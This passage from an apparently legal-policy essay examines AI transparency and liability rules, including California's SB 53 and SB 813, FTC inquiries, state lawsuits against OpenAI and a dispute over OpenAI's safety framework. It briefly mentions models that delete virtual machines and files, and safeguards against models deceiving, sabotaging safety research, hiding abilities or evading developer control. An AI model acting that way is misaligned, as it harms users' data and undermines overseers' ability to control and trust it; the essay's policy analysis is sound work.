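California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. "Property" includes intangible property, so lost data could count towards the $1 billion, though the loss of a developer's side-project database would fall far below that threshold.

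With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a report that lists the model's intended uses, any restrictions on its use, the languages it supports and a way to contact the company. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in a system card. OpenAI could therefore have met the requirements for GPT-5.6 without mentioning the three virtual machines that the model deleted by mistake.

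SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk, how developers manage it and, for large developers, whether they follow their published safety framework. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 card that rates of misbehaviour remained low. If that had been false, California would first have had to show that the sentence concerned one of these subjects. The ban also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

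Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that only the Attorney General can sue over these violations, so a user who relied on a false statement can't sue under this part of the law.

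Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, but this category too covers only events such as deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. The public can't request the reports. From 2027, the state will instead publish an annual summary without names.

One rule in SB 53 would suit any risk disclosure. A developer may redact its published documents for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years, which lets an investigator compare it with the published one.

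New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 and also focuses on severe harm, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires an outside audit. Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly independent audits from 2028. These could show whether a company's records support its published statements, but an audit limited to catastrophic risk could pass a company whose agent regularly deleted files.

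California dropped outside audits from SB 53 before passing it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, predicted in February that they could return, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In September, the state passed a voluntary version, SB 813. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on choosing and regulating "independent verification organisations", which will assess AI systems, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. The assessors could choose to test for deleted files and leaked passwords. That would make SB 813 more useful to ordinary users than SB 53,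 but only for products whose makers agreed to an assessment.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that it considers unlawful. The order also asks federal agencies to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI (Edwards, 2026, *Executive Order Seeks to Challenge Restrictive State AI Laws*). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court or Congress overrides it.

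The federal government has relied mainly on promises from companies. In September 2026, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that they agreed to four layers of controls and audits, including measures to stop models from gaining unintended access to other systems. The one-page accord lets the companies decide what their disclosures contain.

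Jay Clayton, who heads the federal task force on AI, wants firmer rules on incidents. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), he said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." The task force has since called incident reporting a national security duty. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the account it relays mentions no way to check compliance and no penalty for failing to report.

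### Lawsuits over deceptive claims

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices even when they create no risk of catastrophe. These practices include statements and omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their decisions. The invented maker discussed earlier claimed that its agent couldn't change files outside the project folder, which was untrue on Windows. The FTC could act on a claim like that even if the agent had deleted only one folder. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek fines if the company breaks it.

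The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the inquiry concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. The agency had not announced any finding when it confirmed the inquiry, according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026). In October, it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. If the FTC obtains the companies' test records, it can compare them with what customers read.

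State governments have gone further and sued. Florida filed the first of these cases against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The state accuses them of hiding serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida is suing under its deceptive trade practices law, among other grounds, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. That limit is lower than California's $1 million, but the total could be larger if a court counted each misled user as a violation.

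Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. They allege that it promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing risks such as dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions. In Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replies that no system is perfect, that the company has introduced protections for different ages and that it will keep improving its safeguards. The courts have not yet ruled on the states' claims.

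These cases concern a chatbot and mostly involve harm to people's health, but their legal basis could extend to coding agents. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the eight states claim that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable users to serious risks. A state could make the same argument against a company that advertised an agent as safe to leave unattended when the company's own tests showed that the agent deleted files.

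### Did OpenAI keep a published promise?

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused the company of breaking SB 53 by not following its own published safety framework.

According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which it said requires them only if a model combines high cybersecurity risk with the ability to act on its own over long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

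The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets", because the law lets each company write its own plan. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", which doesn't show whether it opened an investigation.

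OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but a reader of the framework couldn't have known this. A promise gives the public little protection if its author has to explain it when a product ships. SB 53 requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, but OpenAI could argue that it had only explained the old wording and so had nothing to republish.

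The good-faith exception might not protect OpenAI, because it covers only statements. SB 53 separately requires large developers to follow their frameworks, and an analysis for the California Legislature lists failure to do so among the grounds for a penalty. If the framework clearly required the safeguards, OpenAI's sincere belief that it didn't might not be a defence. But the framework's wording was ambiguous, which makes it harder to prove that OpenAI failed to follow the framework.

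### Vaguer disclosures or better ones?

The complaint shows why lawyers may prefer vague wording. A promise to use a named safeguard for every high-risk model is much easier to break than a promise to apply "appropriate safeguards". The ban on false statements also encourages companies to say less, because they can lower their risk by publishing only what the law requires.

A specific disclosure can also help people who sue the maker. If a maker writes that its agent sometimes deletes home folders, it can hardly claim later that it didn't know. Many EU countries allow a maker to defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A maker that disclosed the defect could lose this defence.

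Vague wording offers less protection than it seems to. If OpenAI had faced a claim under the new Directive, it could not have kept the counts from a court by leaving them out of the GPT-5.6 card. The FTC can also treat a misleading omission as deception. In a case about inadequate warnings, "Claude can make mistakes" would probably help the maker less than a sentence naming the setting and the files at risk. Makers also have some protection if they improve a warning after an accident, because US federal courts generally don't let claimants use the improvement to prove that the earlier warning was inadequate.

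A company might respond by testing less, since it can't hand over results it never collected. The Directive limits the benefit of doing so. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect once the claimant shows that it is likely. A maker without test records would then have trouble proving that the product wasn't defective.

The effect of liability therefore probably depends on the type of rule. A ban on false statements encourages vagueness unless the law also requires specifics, while access to a company's records makes vagueness less useful. SB 53 sensibly combines such a ban with required content, but little of that content would help someone choosing a permission mode. Legislators could require makers of agents that change files to publish the scope, failure modes, number of failures and trials, and accepted risks. They could keep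 the good-faith exception for figures that later prove wrong, as long as the maker corrects them promptly.

An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a stronger reward. Courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, unless the claimant proved otherwise. The digest of the final law contains no such presumption. The presumption would have encouraged developers to submit to outside checks, but it might also have protected them against a claim over deleted files when the certifier had tested only for biological weapons. A fairer version would protect a developer only against claims about failures that the developer had disclosed and the certifier had tested for.
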